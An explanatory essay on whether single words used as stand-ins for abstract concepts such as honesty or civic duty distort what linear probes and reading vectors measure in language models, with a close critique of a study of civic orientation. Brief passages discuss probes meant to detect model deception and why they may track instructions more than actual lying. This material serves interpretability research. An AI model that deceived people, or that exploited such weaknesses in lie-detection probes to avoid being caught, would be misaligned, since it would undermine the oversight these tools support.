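# Does the chosen word change what a probe measures? Single words as stand-ins for abstract concepts in language models

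## Probes, concept words and reference words

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. As it processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers that nobody designed or labeled. To find an abstract concept in those numbers, such as honesty or civic duty, researchers usually choose a word to stand for it, put the word in a prompt, and record what changes inside the model. They treat this change as the model's version of the concept.

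The word chosen to stand for an abstract concept is part of the operationalisation, the procedure that makes the concept measurable. A prompt containing "honest" introduces both the idea of honesty and a particular word with its own patterns of use, and a measurement built on that prompt may reflect either. Researchers have to check whether another word would give the same result.

### What a probe reads

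A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For each token, it computes a list of numbers called a hidden state (or activation), which it revises at every layer, one of the network's successive processing steps. Most of the experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) use Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers and hidden states of 5,376 numbers.

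Layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of a prompt keeps traces of words that came long before. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that this happens even in networks with random, untrained weights. They disturbed the hidden states of one sentence in a list of nine. A simple readout 256 tokens after the end of the list picked the right sentence 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent without the disturbance. The disturbance was eight times the size of a typical hidden state, so ordinary words presumably leave fainter traces.

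A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in its list, and a direction as an arrow in that space. Projecting the point onto the arrow gives how far along the arrow it lies. The projection is the dot product of the two lists (multiply them number by number and add up the products) divided by the arrow's length. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows regardless of their length. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two random arrows in 5,376 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.3 can be much more significant there than in two dimensions.

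A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and turns it into a label or a score. The researcher fits the weights on examples with known labels, without changing the model. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can recover the information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Rubin and colleagues studied OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training checkpoints. At one early stage of training, a probe identified the disturbed sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1 percent.

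To steer a model rather than probe it, a researcher adds a direction to the hidden states as the model runs, at a chosen strength, and checks whether the output changes. A direction that classifies a concept accurately may not steer the model well. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of finding a direction for utility (how pleasant a situation is). The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, classified scenarios most accurately but had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

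### The reading-vector method

Most of the work on word-defined directions goes back in some form to that 2023 paper. Its method, linear artificial tomography, takes its name and outline from brain scanning. For honesty it goes like this:

1. Write pairs of prompts. One begins "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", the other has "a dishonest person" in the same place, and the same true statement follows in both as the model's reply. Apart from the article, only the adjective differs.
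2. Run both prompts through the model and record the hidden state at the last token. Cutting the reply off after each successive token yields many such pairs from one statement.
3. Subtract one hidden state from the other within each pair, put the differences on a common scale, and reverse the sign of every second one.
4. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads most. The first component is the reading vector.
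5. Score a new text by taking the dot product of its hidden state with the reading vector.

Step 3 reverses the sign of every second difference so that principal component analysis doesn't remove the direction the researcher is looking for. The analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of the differences, and if they all point the same way, that average is the direction the researcher wants. Reversing every second difference puts half of them at each end of a line, which makes the line the direction of greatest spread. The researcher then uses labels to determine which end counts as honest.

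The two prompts in a pair contain the same statement, so their last token is the same, and any difference between the hidden states there comes from the adjective earlier in the prompt. A probe that reads the last token therefore doesn't read the word "honest" directly, but it can still pick up information about which adjective was used.

Zou and colleagues report that between 5 and 128 pairs usually suffice, and that the honesty vector distinguished honest from dishonest instructions with over 90 percent accuracy on unseen examples. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unseen examples used the same two instructions, so a direction that detected only which adjective was in the prompt would have done just as well. They also tested replies with no honesty instruction, where the model had an incentive to lie. These tests bear more directly on the concept, but they were mostly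 worked demonstrations, and the paper leaves a full evaluation of lie detection to later research. Adding the vector to the hidden states did make the model's statements more honest, and subtracting it produced lies.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists a supervised linear probe as the practical alternative to principal component analysis. A simpler method, the mean difference, averages the hidden states for each kind of prompt and subtracts one average from the other. It did best overall in Zou and colleagues' utility comparison. All of these methods depend on the same pairs and can only find what differs between the two sides.

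For some concepts the paper uses a different template, "Consider the amount of" followed by the concept's name and a scenario. The name stays fixed while the scenarios vary. With "truthfulness" as the concept, three different sets of example questions gave similar accuracy on a test of common misconceptions (65.9, 69.8 and 69.8 percent for the largest model). The paper presents this as a sign of a consistent internal concept of truth. The comparison varied the examples but kept the task design, so it gives little evidence about how another word in the template would have affected accuracy.

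### A concept vector from a single word

A shorter method has become common in research on whether models can report on their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models the prompt "Tell me about {word}" for each of 50 random words, recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. Lindsey then added the result, which represented the concept, to the model's hidden states during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The two best models noticed the thought and named the concept about 20 percent of the time.

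Macar and colleagues used the same method on 500 words, among them "bread", "justice" and "orchids", with 100 baseline words. Rubin and colleagues changed the prompt to "Here is a word:", averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the word itself, and subtracted the same average for 99 baseline words. They therefore measured at the word rather than at the end of the prompt, which ties the measurement closely to the vocabulary.

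This method uses a baseline average in place of a chosen opposite. Subtracting the average removes what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that each is a request for information. It leaves what is particular to the word, including its meaning, its spelling and the words it tends to appear with. The resulting vectors are nearly unrelated to one another on average (Macar and colleagues give a mean cosine of 0.032), but one would expect roughly that after subtracting a shared average, whether the remainder is mostly meaning or mostly vocabulary.

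Macar and colleagues acknowledge that adding a "bread" direction in a late layer unsurprisingly means the model can produce the token "bread". Their automated grader also marked either the word or a closely related concept as correct. Whether the researchers inserted the word or the concept hardly matters for testing if a model can detect an intrusion, but the difference is very important to anyone who uses the vector for "justice" to measure how much justice figures in the model's handling of other text.

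### Three places where the wording enters

The concept word is the most visible choice. "Honest" could have been "truthful" or "sincere", and each word would add its own associations to the difference.

The reference word matters as much as the concept word, because the direction runs from one to the other. For power-seeking, Zou and colleagues contrasted "an ambitious, power-seeking" person with "a docile, power-aversive" one. The resulting direction reflects the difference between docility and ambition as well as any difference related to power. If the contrast had been with a generous person, the direction would have been different even with the same concept word.

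The texts that a researcher scores may contain the concept word, a near-synonym, a phrase that often accompanies the concept, or none of these. In the 2023 paper, the immorality indicator activated on the words "use the gun" in harmless output, and the paper suggests that the phrase's strong association with immoral behaviour may be the cause. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) uses a direction built from the word "civic" to score scenarios that contain no civic vocabulary.

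### Perfect separation with the wrong direction

Lexical content is information about which words occur in a text. Conceptual content is information about what the text means, whichever words express it. A hidden state normally carries both, since predicting the next token requires both.

Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers. The first represents whether the concept is present, and the second whether the chosen word is. Reference prompts sit at (0, 0). Prompts with the concept word sit at (1, 3), because the word also introduces the concept and, in this invented model, the word's own effect on the hidden state is three times as large as the concept's. The mean difference is (1, 3). A text's score is the dot product of its hidden state with (1, 3), divided by 10, so reference prompts score 0 and concept-word prompts score 1.

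| Text | Hidden state (concept, word) | Dot product with (1, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference prompt | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt with the concept word | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Concept present, word absent | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Word present, concept absent | (0, 3) | 9 | 0.9 |

The probe classifies every text of the first two kinds correctly. But it gives a score of 0.1 to a passage that describes honest conduct without the word "honest", and 0.9 to a passage where the word is irrelevant, such as part of a shop's name. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would misclassify both passages.

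More prompts from the same template do not help. The two numbers rise and fall together in every training pair, so a thousand pairs give the same direction as ten, and principal component analysis gives the same direction as the mean difference. If the word's mark is *w* instead of 3, a text with the concept but without the word scores 1/(1 + *w*²), which is 0.5 when *w* is 1 and 0.9 when *w* is a third. Accuracy on held-out pairs stays at 100 percent whatever the value of *w*, so we cannot tell from it whether a probe measures nearly all concept or nearly all vocabulary.

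Steering doesn't distinguish the concept from the word either. Adding (1, 3) to a hidden state at (0, 0) moves it to (1, 3), which adds both the concept and the word, so either may cause a change in the model's output.

The example is much simpler than a real network. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, no coordinate is labelled as the concept, and lexical and conceptual content may not lie along separate directions. The size of the word's effect on the hidden state has to be measured for each model and word.

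### When people disagree about what the word means

The natural check is synonym substitution, which means repeating the measurement with a word of similar meaning to see whether the result holds. This is fairly easy for "large", since most speakers will accept "big", but speakers don't agree in the same way on substitutes for democracy and related concepts.

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave the classic philosophical account of why people keep arguing over democracy, or over what counts as a work of art. They have "no one clearly definable general use" of the term to appeal to, and they go on arguing even after everyone has seen this. Gallie's first condition for such a concept is that the term praises some achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and changing circumstances can alter what counts in ways that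 no one can specify in advance. Each party also knows that others contest its own use of the term and has some grasp of their criteria.

Gallie imagines a bowling championship with no scores or judges, in which the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team's supporters value speed, others value direction or swerve, and each group calls its own team "the champions". A researcher who used "fastest" as a synonym for "best" would be adopting one group's standard.

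Political theorists have applied Gallie's account to democracy in particular. *Essentially contested concepts* (Collier, Hidalgo and Maciuceanu, 2006) applies it at length to two concepts, one of which is democracy. *What Do We Mean by Democracy?* (2018) attributes the dispute to political practice rather than to the concept itself. On either view, someone choosing words for a probe faces much the same practical difficulty, because the people whose text trained the model disagreed about what democracy means.

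Possible replacements for "civic" include "communal", "participatory" and "law-abiding", each of which stresses a different part of the idea. In the two-number example, an exact synonym would change only the word coordinate. When the concept is contested, a substitute may well change the concept coordinate too. If the score then shifts, the probe may have been responding to the original word rather than the concept, or the new word may name a different conception of citizenship that the model represents well.

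## A study of civic orientation that swaps one adjective

Ceresa and Ceresa's *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, from April 2026, begins with political theory. The authors hold that people can act as democratic citizens only if they can see who occupies which position, who owes what to whom, and what an institution is for. For example, a judge's words can be a ruling because of the judge's position, while the same words from a friend cannot. The authors suspect that language models have instead learned to treat questions about shared life as matters of individual judgment. They call this mismatch a deficit of "ontology", meaning the basic distinctions that organise a model's internal representations.

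Their claim is about hidden states, not output. They accept that a model can produce civic-sounding text when a prompt calls for it, but they want to measure the orientation the model falls back on when the prompt doesn't mention one.

### Four primitives and their adjectives

The authors break civic reasoning into four "civic primitives". Each one has to be necessary for interpreting an action as part of a shared institution, and none may reduce to the others. They leave out trust, authority, legitimacy and power because they think these derive from the four. To measure a primitive, they choose an adjective for it and a reference word to set against it:

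- Role is the position someone holds, such as teacher or judge. The adjective is "communal", against "individual".
- Responsibility covers the obligations attached to that position and the ways of tracing accountability for them. The adjective is "obligated", against "procedural".
- Relationship is how roles connect, including who has authority over whom. The adjective is "accountable", against "autonomous".
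- Purpose is the public good that the other three serve, even when people dispute what it is. The adjective is "collaborative", against "administrative".

Some of these adjectives fit loosely. A judge has a role whether or not she is a communal person, and "collaborative" describes a way of working more than an aim. "Accountable" is the most awkward because it stands for relationship, but the study's definitions put accountability under responsibility. On Llama 2, the main model in the study, "accountable" is the only one of the four adjectives that scores high against "independent", and the study concludes that relationship holds up while responsibility collapses. If "accountable" had stood for responsibility, the same score would have shown that responsibility holds up.

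### Prompts, scenarios and models

Every training prompt opens with "Pretend you're a [word] person responding to this situation" and continues with a short scenario. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the adjective and its article. The 100 scenarios are all about other people in everyday life, such as someone leaving a phone on a bench, a streetlight that has been out for weeks, or a friend who wants help with a lie. The authors use the method of Zou and colleagues to find a reading vector from 80 of the pairs, then test it on the other 20. It classifies all 20 correctly, but a direction that mostly captured vocabulary would also have done so.

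The scores come from 35 different texts, such as "You find an error in something that has already been shared with others." Each ends with "What do you do?", and none has the "Pretend you're" opening or any of the contrasting adjectives. The authors project the hidden state at the last token onto the reading vector and treat the result as the model's default orientation. They wrote both sets of scenarios with help from Claude, Anthropic's model, and then revised them.

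The study excluded workplace and institutional vocabulary from the training scenarios so that the vectors would reflect the model's view of human life in general. This is a reasonable control, but it means that a theory about teachers, judges and caseworkers is tested on scenarios about lost phones and noisy neighbours.

The study covers three open instruction-tuned models: Llama-2-13b-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, both from 2023, and Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 2024. The authors took readings about two-thirds of the way through each network, at the 13th-from-last of 40 layers in Llama 2 and the 11th-from-last of 32 in the other two. They chose Llama 2 and its layer to match the honesty experiments of Zou and colleagues. The models were roughly two to three years old when the paper came out, and the authors tested nothing newer. They list larger models and models with different training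 data as an open question.

### From a dot product to a score

A dot product has no natural unit, so the authors rescale it until 0 stands for the reference pole and 1 for the civic pole. They describe this step in words and print no formula. The likely formula below is therefore a reconstruction. Write *v* for the reading vector, *h* for the hidden state of a test text, and *m*(ref) and *m*(civic) for the average hidden states of the two kinds of training prompt:

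score = (*v*·*h* − *v*·*m*(ref)) / (*v*·*m*(civic) − *v*·*m*(ref))

In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) set up a scale in the same way to control whether a model refuses a request. They put 0 at the average hidden state for examples without refusal and 1 at the average for examples with refusal.

Suppose the "independent" prompts have an average dot product of 20 and the "civic" prompts 30. A test text at 22 then scores 0.2, one at 18 scores −0.2, and one at 31 scores 1.1. The formula can therefore produce scores below 0 and above 1, as the authors report. On Llama 3, "obligated" against "independent" scores −0.176 and "accountable" against "autonomous" scores 1.034. These values rule out reading the score as a probability or a percentage, but they do not confirm the reconstruction, because a scale based on the lowest and highest training prompts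 could also produce them.

### The scores

The table gives the Llama 2 results for "civic" against eight reference words, with standard errors between 0.004 and 0.012. The last column, calculated from the score using the reconstructed formula, compares the test texts' distance from the reference prompts with their distance from the civic prompts, both measured along the reading vector.

| Reference word | Score | Distance to reference prompts ÷ distance to civic prompts |
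|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.202 | 0.25 |
| professional | 0.298 | 0.42 |
| analytical | 0.328 | 0.49 |
| compliant | 0.488 | 0.95 |
| practical | 0.568 | 1.3 |
| transactional | 0.654 | 1.9 |
| procedural | 0.721 | 2.6 |
| detached | 0.746 | 2.9 |

The authors interpret this as a specific deficit. They think the model leans towards civic reasoning when the alternative is rule-following or detachment, but gives independence and professionalism priority over it.

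They then score each of the four primitives twice, first against its own reference word and then against "independent", the common reference for all four.

| Contrast | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role: communal / individual | 0.082 | 0.291 | 0.376 |
| Purpose: collaborative / administrative | 0.562 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Responsibility: obligated / procedural | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.413 |
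| Relationship: accountable / autonomous | 0.954 | 0.600 | 1.034 |
| Role: communal / independent | −0.047 | 0.008 | −0.039 |
| Purpose: collaborative / independent | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.334 |
| Responsibility: obligated / independent | 0.219 | 0.052 | −0.176 |
| Relationship: accountable / independent | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.801 |
| Honesty: honest / untruthful | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.905 |

The most consistent result is "communal" against "independent", which stays within 0.05 of zero on all three models. Purpose and responsibility also fall below 0.5 against "independent" on all three, but relationship does so only on Mistral. The other values vary a good deal between models. Responsibility against its own reference word is above 0.5 on Llama 2 (0.673) but below it on Llama 3 (0.413).

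According to the authors, the models have the ingredients of civic reasoning but organise them under an independent frame. Two results give this some support. If the test texts scored low simply because they lack the word "civic", they would probably score low against every reference word, but four of the eight scores are above 0.5. The pattern also appears in models from two companies, which makes a quirk of one network less likely. The authors leave it to further research to establish whether the pattern leads to worse answers in institutional settings.

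Along these directions, a plain question about a dilemma leaves the model in a state closer to the one produced by "an independent person" than to the one produced by "a civic person". This is easier to defend than the claim that the model has a default orientation, because that claim depends on what the middle of the scale means.

### Whether 0.5 is a neutral point

The authors count any score below 0.5 as a lean towards the reference word. Under the reconstructed formula, 0.5 is only the midpoint between two averages, and there are two reasons to doubt that a neutral text would score 0.5.

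Adjectives differ in strength. "Individual" adds little to "a person", so a text with no adjective should score close to the "individual" prompts regardless of what the model has learned about community. "A civic person" is an unusual phrase and may move the hidden state much further. If "independent" moves it one unit in one direction and "civic" moves it four units in the other, a text with neither word scores 0.2, almost exactly the reported 0.202, without the model favoring independence at all. The high scores are ambiguous in the same way. The test texts are almost three times as far from the "detached" prompts as from the "civic" ones, which may mean that the model is civic by default or only that "detached" is a strong word.

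The test texts also lack the opening that all the training prompts share, and they end with a question. These differences change the hidden state too, and any part of the change that lies along the reading vector changes the score. As an invented example, suppose the two poles are 10 units apart and removing the opening moves the hidden state 50 units, in a direction with a cosine of −0.1 to the reading vector. The text then moves 5 units towards the reference pole, and its score drops by 0.5. A cosine of this size is larger than chance would usually give in a space with thousands of dimensions, but some overlap would not be surprising, because the reading vector comes from instructions to play a kind of person and the missing opening is an instruction to play a person.

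The scores outside the range support the same conclusion. Taken literally, −0.176 means that Llama 3 is more "independent", relative to "obligated", when asked a plain question than when told to pretend to be an independent person. An offset from the change of format seems a simpler explanation, though the literal reading is possible.

Either a stable default orientation or a constant offset from the missing opening would produce the small standard errors. For "communal" against "independent" on Llama 2, the standard error across the 35 texts is 0.006, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.035 (the standard error times the square root of 35). So a dilemma about taking sides in a quarrel and one about accepting undeserved credit get nearly the same score. The standard error only measures how much the texts differ from one another, so an offset they all share doesn't affect it.

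Marshall and colleagues discuss a related mistake, treating a hidden state of all zeros as the absence of a concept. They point out that typical hidden states lie far from zero and that the usual level of most behaviours in a network isn't "none", so a scale needs a reference point taken from data. They also checked their scale against behaviour by setting the score to different values and measuring how often the model refused. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, also one of the three models in the civic study, scores of 0 and 1 gave imperfect control over refusal, while −0.5 and 1.5 gave nearly complete control. Ceresa and Ceresa have no corresponding measure of civic and independent answers, so they can't say at what score the model would switch from one to the other.

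An easy check would be to put the 35 test texts into the training template, once with each adjective and once with none ("Pretend you're a person responding to this situation"). If the versions with adjectives scored near 0 and 1, the scale would apply to the new texts too, and the version without an adjective would give a better neutral point than 0.5. The authors report no such test.

### Honesty as the benchmark

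Ceresa and Ceresa's "central empirical point" is that on Llama 2, at the same layer and with the same method, honesty scores 0.707 and civic role scores −0.047 against "independent". They would consider themselves wrong, and report no deficit, if civic reasoning scored about as high as honesty.

The two scores are hard to compare because they measure different kinds of contrast. The honesty vector contrasts "an honest person" with "an untruthful person", and nobody can be fully both, whereas someone can easily be both communal and independent. The authors write that none of their eight reference words is "inherently opposed to civic life". The closest to an opposite is probably "detached", and against that word "civic" scores 0.746, slightly above honesty. By the authors' criterion, then, the contrast most like the honesty benchmark shows no deficit.

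Four of the 16 civic scores on Llama 2 are above 0.707, and the headline comparison uses the lowest of the 16. The authors chose "independent" because it was the reference word that dominated "civic" most strongly. But they also warn that scores for different primitives can't be compared directly when the reference words differ, and they introduced the common reference to avoid this problem. The warning also applies to honesty, which has its own reference word. A fairer benchmark would be the score for "honest" against "independent" on the same 100 scenarios. If that were also near zero, the low civic scores would probably have more to do with "independent" than with anything civic.

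The training material also differs. For honesty, the authors used Zou and colleagues' dataset of 611 factual statements labelled true or false. The true statements provided 512 training pairs, compared with 80 pairs of social scenarios for each civic vector. The authors scored both kinds of vector on the same 35 dilemmas. One dilemma asks for "your honest opinion" and mentions the truth, so the honesty test contains its own concept word, while the civic tests do not. This can't explain much of the result, since the honesty score stayed between 0.662 and 0.753 in 200 trials that each dropped five texts at random.

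It is also unclear how closely the honesty vector is related to honesty. Zou and colleagues distinguish an honest model, which asserts what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids asserting falsehoods. The pair "honest" and "untruthful" mixes these two concepts. Each training pair also puts different instructions before the same true statement, so the pairs contain no lies.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses this problem for probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions. Call the rate at which a model lies under the honest instruction *d*(honest) and the rate under the deceptive one *d*(deceptive). With equal numbers of each instruction, and on trials where obeying the deceptive one means answering falsely, the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" at this rate:

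½ × [(1 − *d*(honest)) + *d*(deceptive)]

A model that always follows its instructions has a rate of 1, so the two labels are impossible to tell apart. A model that lies 10 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 60 percent under the deceptive one has a rate of 0.75. In the paper's experimental game, probes of this kind did not rank actual lying consistently.

A further doubt concerns where the hidden states were read. For a function such as honesty, Zou and colleagues read them at the tokens of the model's reply, reasoning that the model has to engage in the function as it writes. The 35 dilemmas in the civic study have no reply, and the reading comes from the end of the prompt. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that even probes trained on spontaneous deception did poorly at the last token of the prompt, which suggests that the hidden state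 held little sign of the coming deception at that point. Probes trained on instructed deception to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart did no better than chance on spontaneous cases, but probes trained on spontaneous replies for the simpler distinction between honest and deceptive were close to perfect on instructed ones. These experiments used different probes and tasks from the civic study, so they do not show that 0.707 is wrong, but they make it weak evidence that Llama 2 was inclined to answer the dilemmas honestly.

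The authors attribute the gap to alignment training, in which developers adjust a model to be more helpful, harmless and honest. They argue that developers targeted honesty but not civic structure. Their main evidence is the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3, where honesty rises from 0.707 to 0.905 and "obligated" against "independent" falls from 0.219 to −0.176. They conclude that better alignment training widened the gap. But other civic scores rose between the same two models: "collaborative" against "independent" went from 0.146 to 0.334, and "communal" against "individual" from 0.082 to 0.376. The models also differ in size and in the text they first learned from, so the change can't be attributed to alignment training alone. Comparing each chat model with its base version, which hasn't had that training, would test the explanation much more directly, but the study includes only instruction-tuned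 models.

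## What the civic study's synonym checks establish

Ceresa and Ceresa measured each primitive with one adjective, then repeated some of the measurements with other words. They report that the direction of the results is "robust to token choice" and describe the findings as "concept-driven, not token-dependent". "Concept-driven" is the stronger claim, because a score can stay the same when the word changes and still not measure the concept.

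### What an unchanged score can mean

When a synonym changes the score, either the probe was responding to vocabulary or the two words differ in meaning. An unchanged score is also ambiguous. The model may represent both words through one concept, as the researcher hopes. It may instead have learned similar patterns for the words because they appear in similar places, as "communal" and "shared" both do before "kitchen". Or the score may hardly depend on the word at all.

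We can illustrate the last possibility by adding a third number, for a synonym, to the invented model that has one number for the concept and one for the word. Prompts with the original word sit at (1, 3, 0), prompts with the synonym at (1, 0, 3), and reference prompts at (0, 0, 0). A text that has the concept but neither word sits at (1, 0, 0), and it scores 0.1 along both the original word's direction and the synonym's. Swapping the words therefore leaves the score unchanged, even though both directions are mostly vocabulary. The civic study's situation is much the same, because none of its test texts contain any of the contrasting adjectives.

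Scoring the synonym's prompts along the original word's direction would be more informative. In this example they score 0.1, but they would score 1 if the direction carried only the concept.

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) developed an earlier, formal version of the synonym test in *Compositionality decomposed*. They based it on the principle of substitutivity from philosophical logic, which holds that replacing part of an expression with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. To avoid the problem of inexact synonyms, they invented a small language of commands, such as "swap" and "repeat", for rearranging strings of letters, and gave four of the commands a second name with exactly the same function. They then counted how often a network produced identical output under either name, whether or not the output was correct. A transformer, the type of network behind today's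 language models, did so 98 percent of the time when both names were equally common in training, and 90 percent of the time when the second name appeared only in the simplest commands.

Identical outputs may only mean that the network learned each name separately and got both right. In the harder condition, Hupkes and colleagues therefore looked at the cases where at least one of the two outputs was wrong. The transformer's outputs matched in only 34 percent of these cases, and the researchers concluded that none of the networks treated the names as true synonyms.

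Their results also show how much typical contexts matter. When the two names appeared in the same contexts, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the transformer's internal vectors for them was 0.08. When the contexts differed, the distance was 0.37, although the two names still meant exactly the same thing.

### Four swaps on one model

Ceresa and Ceresa report four alternative pairs of words, all on Llama 2.

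| Primitive | Original pair | Score | New pair | Score | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | communal / individual | 0.082 | embedded / individual | 0.078 | concept word |
| Relationship | accountable / autonomous | 0.954 | answerable / autonomous | 0.863 | concept word |
| Purpose | collaborative / administrative | 0.562 | consequential / efficient | 0.633 | both |
| Purpose | collaborative / administrative | 0.562 | consequential / utilitarian | 0.663 | both |

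They did not try a substitute for "obligated", the adjective for responsibility, or for "civic" itself, which gives the study its main result.

All four new scores stay on the same side of 0.5 as the originals, which is what "robustness of direction" means in the study. The sizes of the scores are less stable. "Accountable" and "answerable" differ by 0.091, more than five times the standard error of the difference if we combine the two reported errors. By the study's own error bars, then, the two words give different scores, though both are high.

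"Answerable" is also the best synonym of the set. An official who is accountable to voters is answerable to them, and the main risk is that the word can also describe a question that has an answer. "Embedded" is a much looser match for "communal". Some political theorists write of an embedded self, meaning a person shaped by their community, and this fits the study's idea of role quite well. In ordinary text, though, the word more often describes software, videos and journalists. Yet "embedded" reproduced the original score almost exactly, while "answerable" changed it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the score depended mainly on meaning, though two swaps are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

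"Consequential" is hardly a synonym for "collaborative", since one person can make a consequential decision alone and people can collaborate on something trivial. The civic study describes the purpose scores as stable across three reference words, but the concept word changed too, so an effect of one change could have hidden an effect of the other. The only clean comparison is between the two new pairs, which share "consequential". Between them, replacing "efficient" with "utilitarian" raised the score by 0.03.

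Whether two words are synonyms also depends on the sentence. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) built a vocabulary of interchangeable words by asking a language model which candidates could replace a word in a particular sentence without changing its meaning. For "safety" after the words "practice the following sun", the model kept 3 of 43 candidates, "protection", "prevention" and "care". It rejected "security", although it accepted that word in 22 of the 25 sentences collected for "safety". The civic study needs words that are interchangeable in "a ___ person", where both "communal" and "embedded" are unusual. It could have used a similar procedure to choose substitutes before any scores were examined, preferably with people checking the model's judgments.

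The close match for role may also come from the unequal strength of adjectives rather than from meaning. If the reference word moves the hidden state *a* units one way and the concept word *b* units the other, a text with neither word scores

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 11, the score is 0.083, and if *b* is 12, it is 0.077. Doubling *b* from 11 to 22 only lowers the score to 0.043, whereas doubling *b* when it equals *a* lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.33. Differences between concept words are therefore hard to detect when scores are near zero. Since "individual" adds so little to "a person", almost any unusual adjective might score low against it, including "metallic". Ceresa and Ceresa didn't try an unrelated adjective, so we can't tell from the match between 0.082 and 0.078 whether community had anything to do with the score.

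### Words that only a model treats as synonyms

So far "synonym" has meant a word that people would accept as equivalent. A model may group words differently. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found examples by teaching a model new words. They added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. The training examples asked for the kind of answer the invented word was meant to describe and supplied an answer of that kind, such as one that was a single sentence long.

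Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word it had learned for one-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". To an English speaker, this word has little to do with brevity. But when they asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

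They then tested suggested synonyms for seven kinds of answer, measuring how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each word closed. The first synonym for each learned word closed 25 percent of the gap on average and the best one 39 percent, compared with 92 percent for the learned words themselves. "Unrivaled" closed 25 percent of the gap for flattering answers, and "tiny" closed 24 percent for wrong answers. Some suggestions that look sensible to a person did worse. For long answers, "lengthy" closed 13 percent and "detailed" made answers slightly shorter, though the learned word itself closed only 36 percent.

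These experiments measured what the models wrote rather than their hidden states, and the result for "lack" came from an experiment described as informal. Two words can also have the same effect on the length of an answer and differ in every other way. But the results make it risky to assume that words people treat as synonyms are also synonyms for a model. If "embedded" had given a very different role score, the cause could have been quirks in how Llama 2 handles the word, like those seen in Gemma. The match that Ceresa and Ceresa found could equally be a coincidence on one scale, like the match between "lack" and brevity. They could have checked by asking the model to answer the 35 dilemmas as "a communal person" and as "an embedded person" and comparing the answers.

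### Changing the reference word

The study contains a larger test of word choice, though it isn't presented as one. It scores each primitive twice with the same concept word, once against the primitive's own reference word and once against "independent". On Llama 2, the two scores differ as follows.

| Concept word | Own reference word | Score | Score against "independent" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
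| communal | individual | 0.082 | −0.047 | −0.129 |
| collaborative | administrative | 0.562 | 0.146 | −0.416 |
| obligated | procedural | 0.673 | 0.219 | −0.454 |
| accountable | autonomous | 0.954 | 0.810 | −0.144 |

Each of these changes is larger than the 0.091 difference between "accountable" and "answerable". Purpose and responsibility move from the civic side of 0.5 to the independent side, while role stays low and relationship stays high. Scores for "civic" range from 0.202 to 0.746 across the eight reference words.

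Changing the reference word changes the question, so we should expect the result to change somewhat. The same person can be generous compared with a miser and mean compared with a saint. The civic study relies on this when it calls the deficit specific. On this reading, its claim of robustness applies only for a fixed reference word, and that word needs as much justification as the concept word.

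Some of the reference words are also close to synonyms of each other. "An autonomous person" and "an independent person" mean nearly the same thing, and are arguably a closer match than "communal" and "embedded". Replacing "autonomous" with "independent" lowered the relationship score on all three models. On Mistral it fell from 0.600 to 0.326, so the model leans towards accountability when the alternative is autonomy, but away from it when the alternative is independence. Anyone who argues that autonomy and independence are different ideas would have to explain why the replacement reverses the result on Mistral but not on the two Llama models.

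The study's limitations paragraph is more careful than the phrase "concept-driven". According to that paragraph, other prompts or reference words might change the size of the effects, but the dominance of independence was robust across the variations tested. However, none of the four swaps included the word "independent". The study's most quoted number, −0.047 for "communal" against "independent", has no counterpart with "embedded". For purpose and responsibility, the choice of reference word changed both the size of the effect and which side of the scale it fell on.

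Other results in the study give some support to the dominance of independence. Five concept words are paired with "independent" on Llama 2, and all of them except "accountable" score low. If the five words stand for different parts of civic life, as intended, this result suggests that accountability is the one part that independence does not dominate. But a researcher who wanted a single adjective for good citizenship could have chosen any of the five, and the choice would have changed the score by as much as 0.857.

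On Llama 2, the score for role stays low with one loose synonym and with one change of reference word. At least on the Llama models, the score for relationship stays high with a good synonym and with a near-synonym of its reference word. The results for purpose and responsibility depend on the word at the other end of the scale.

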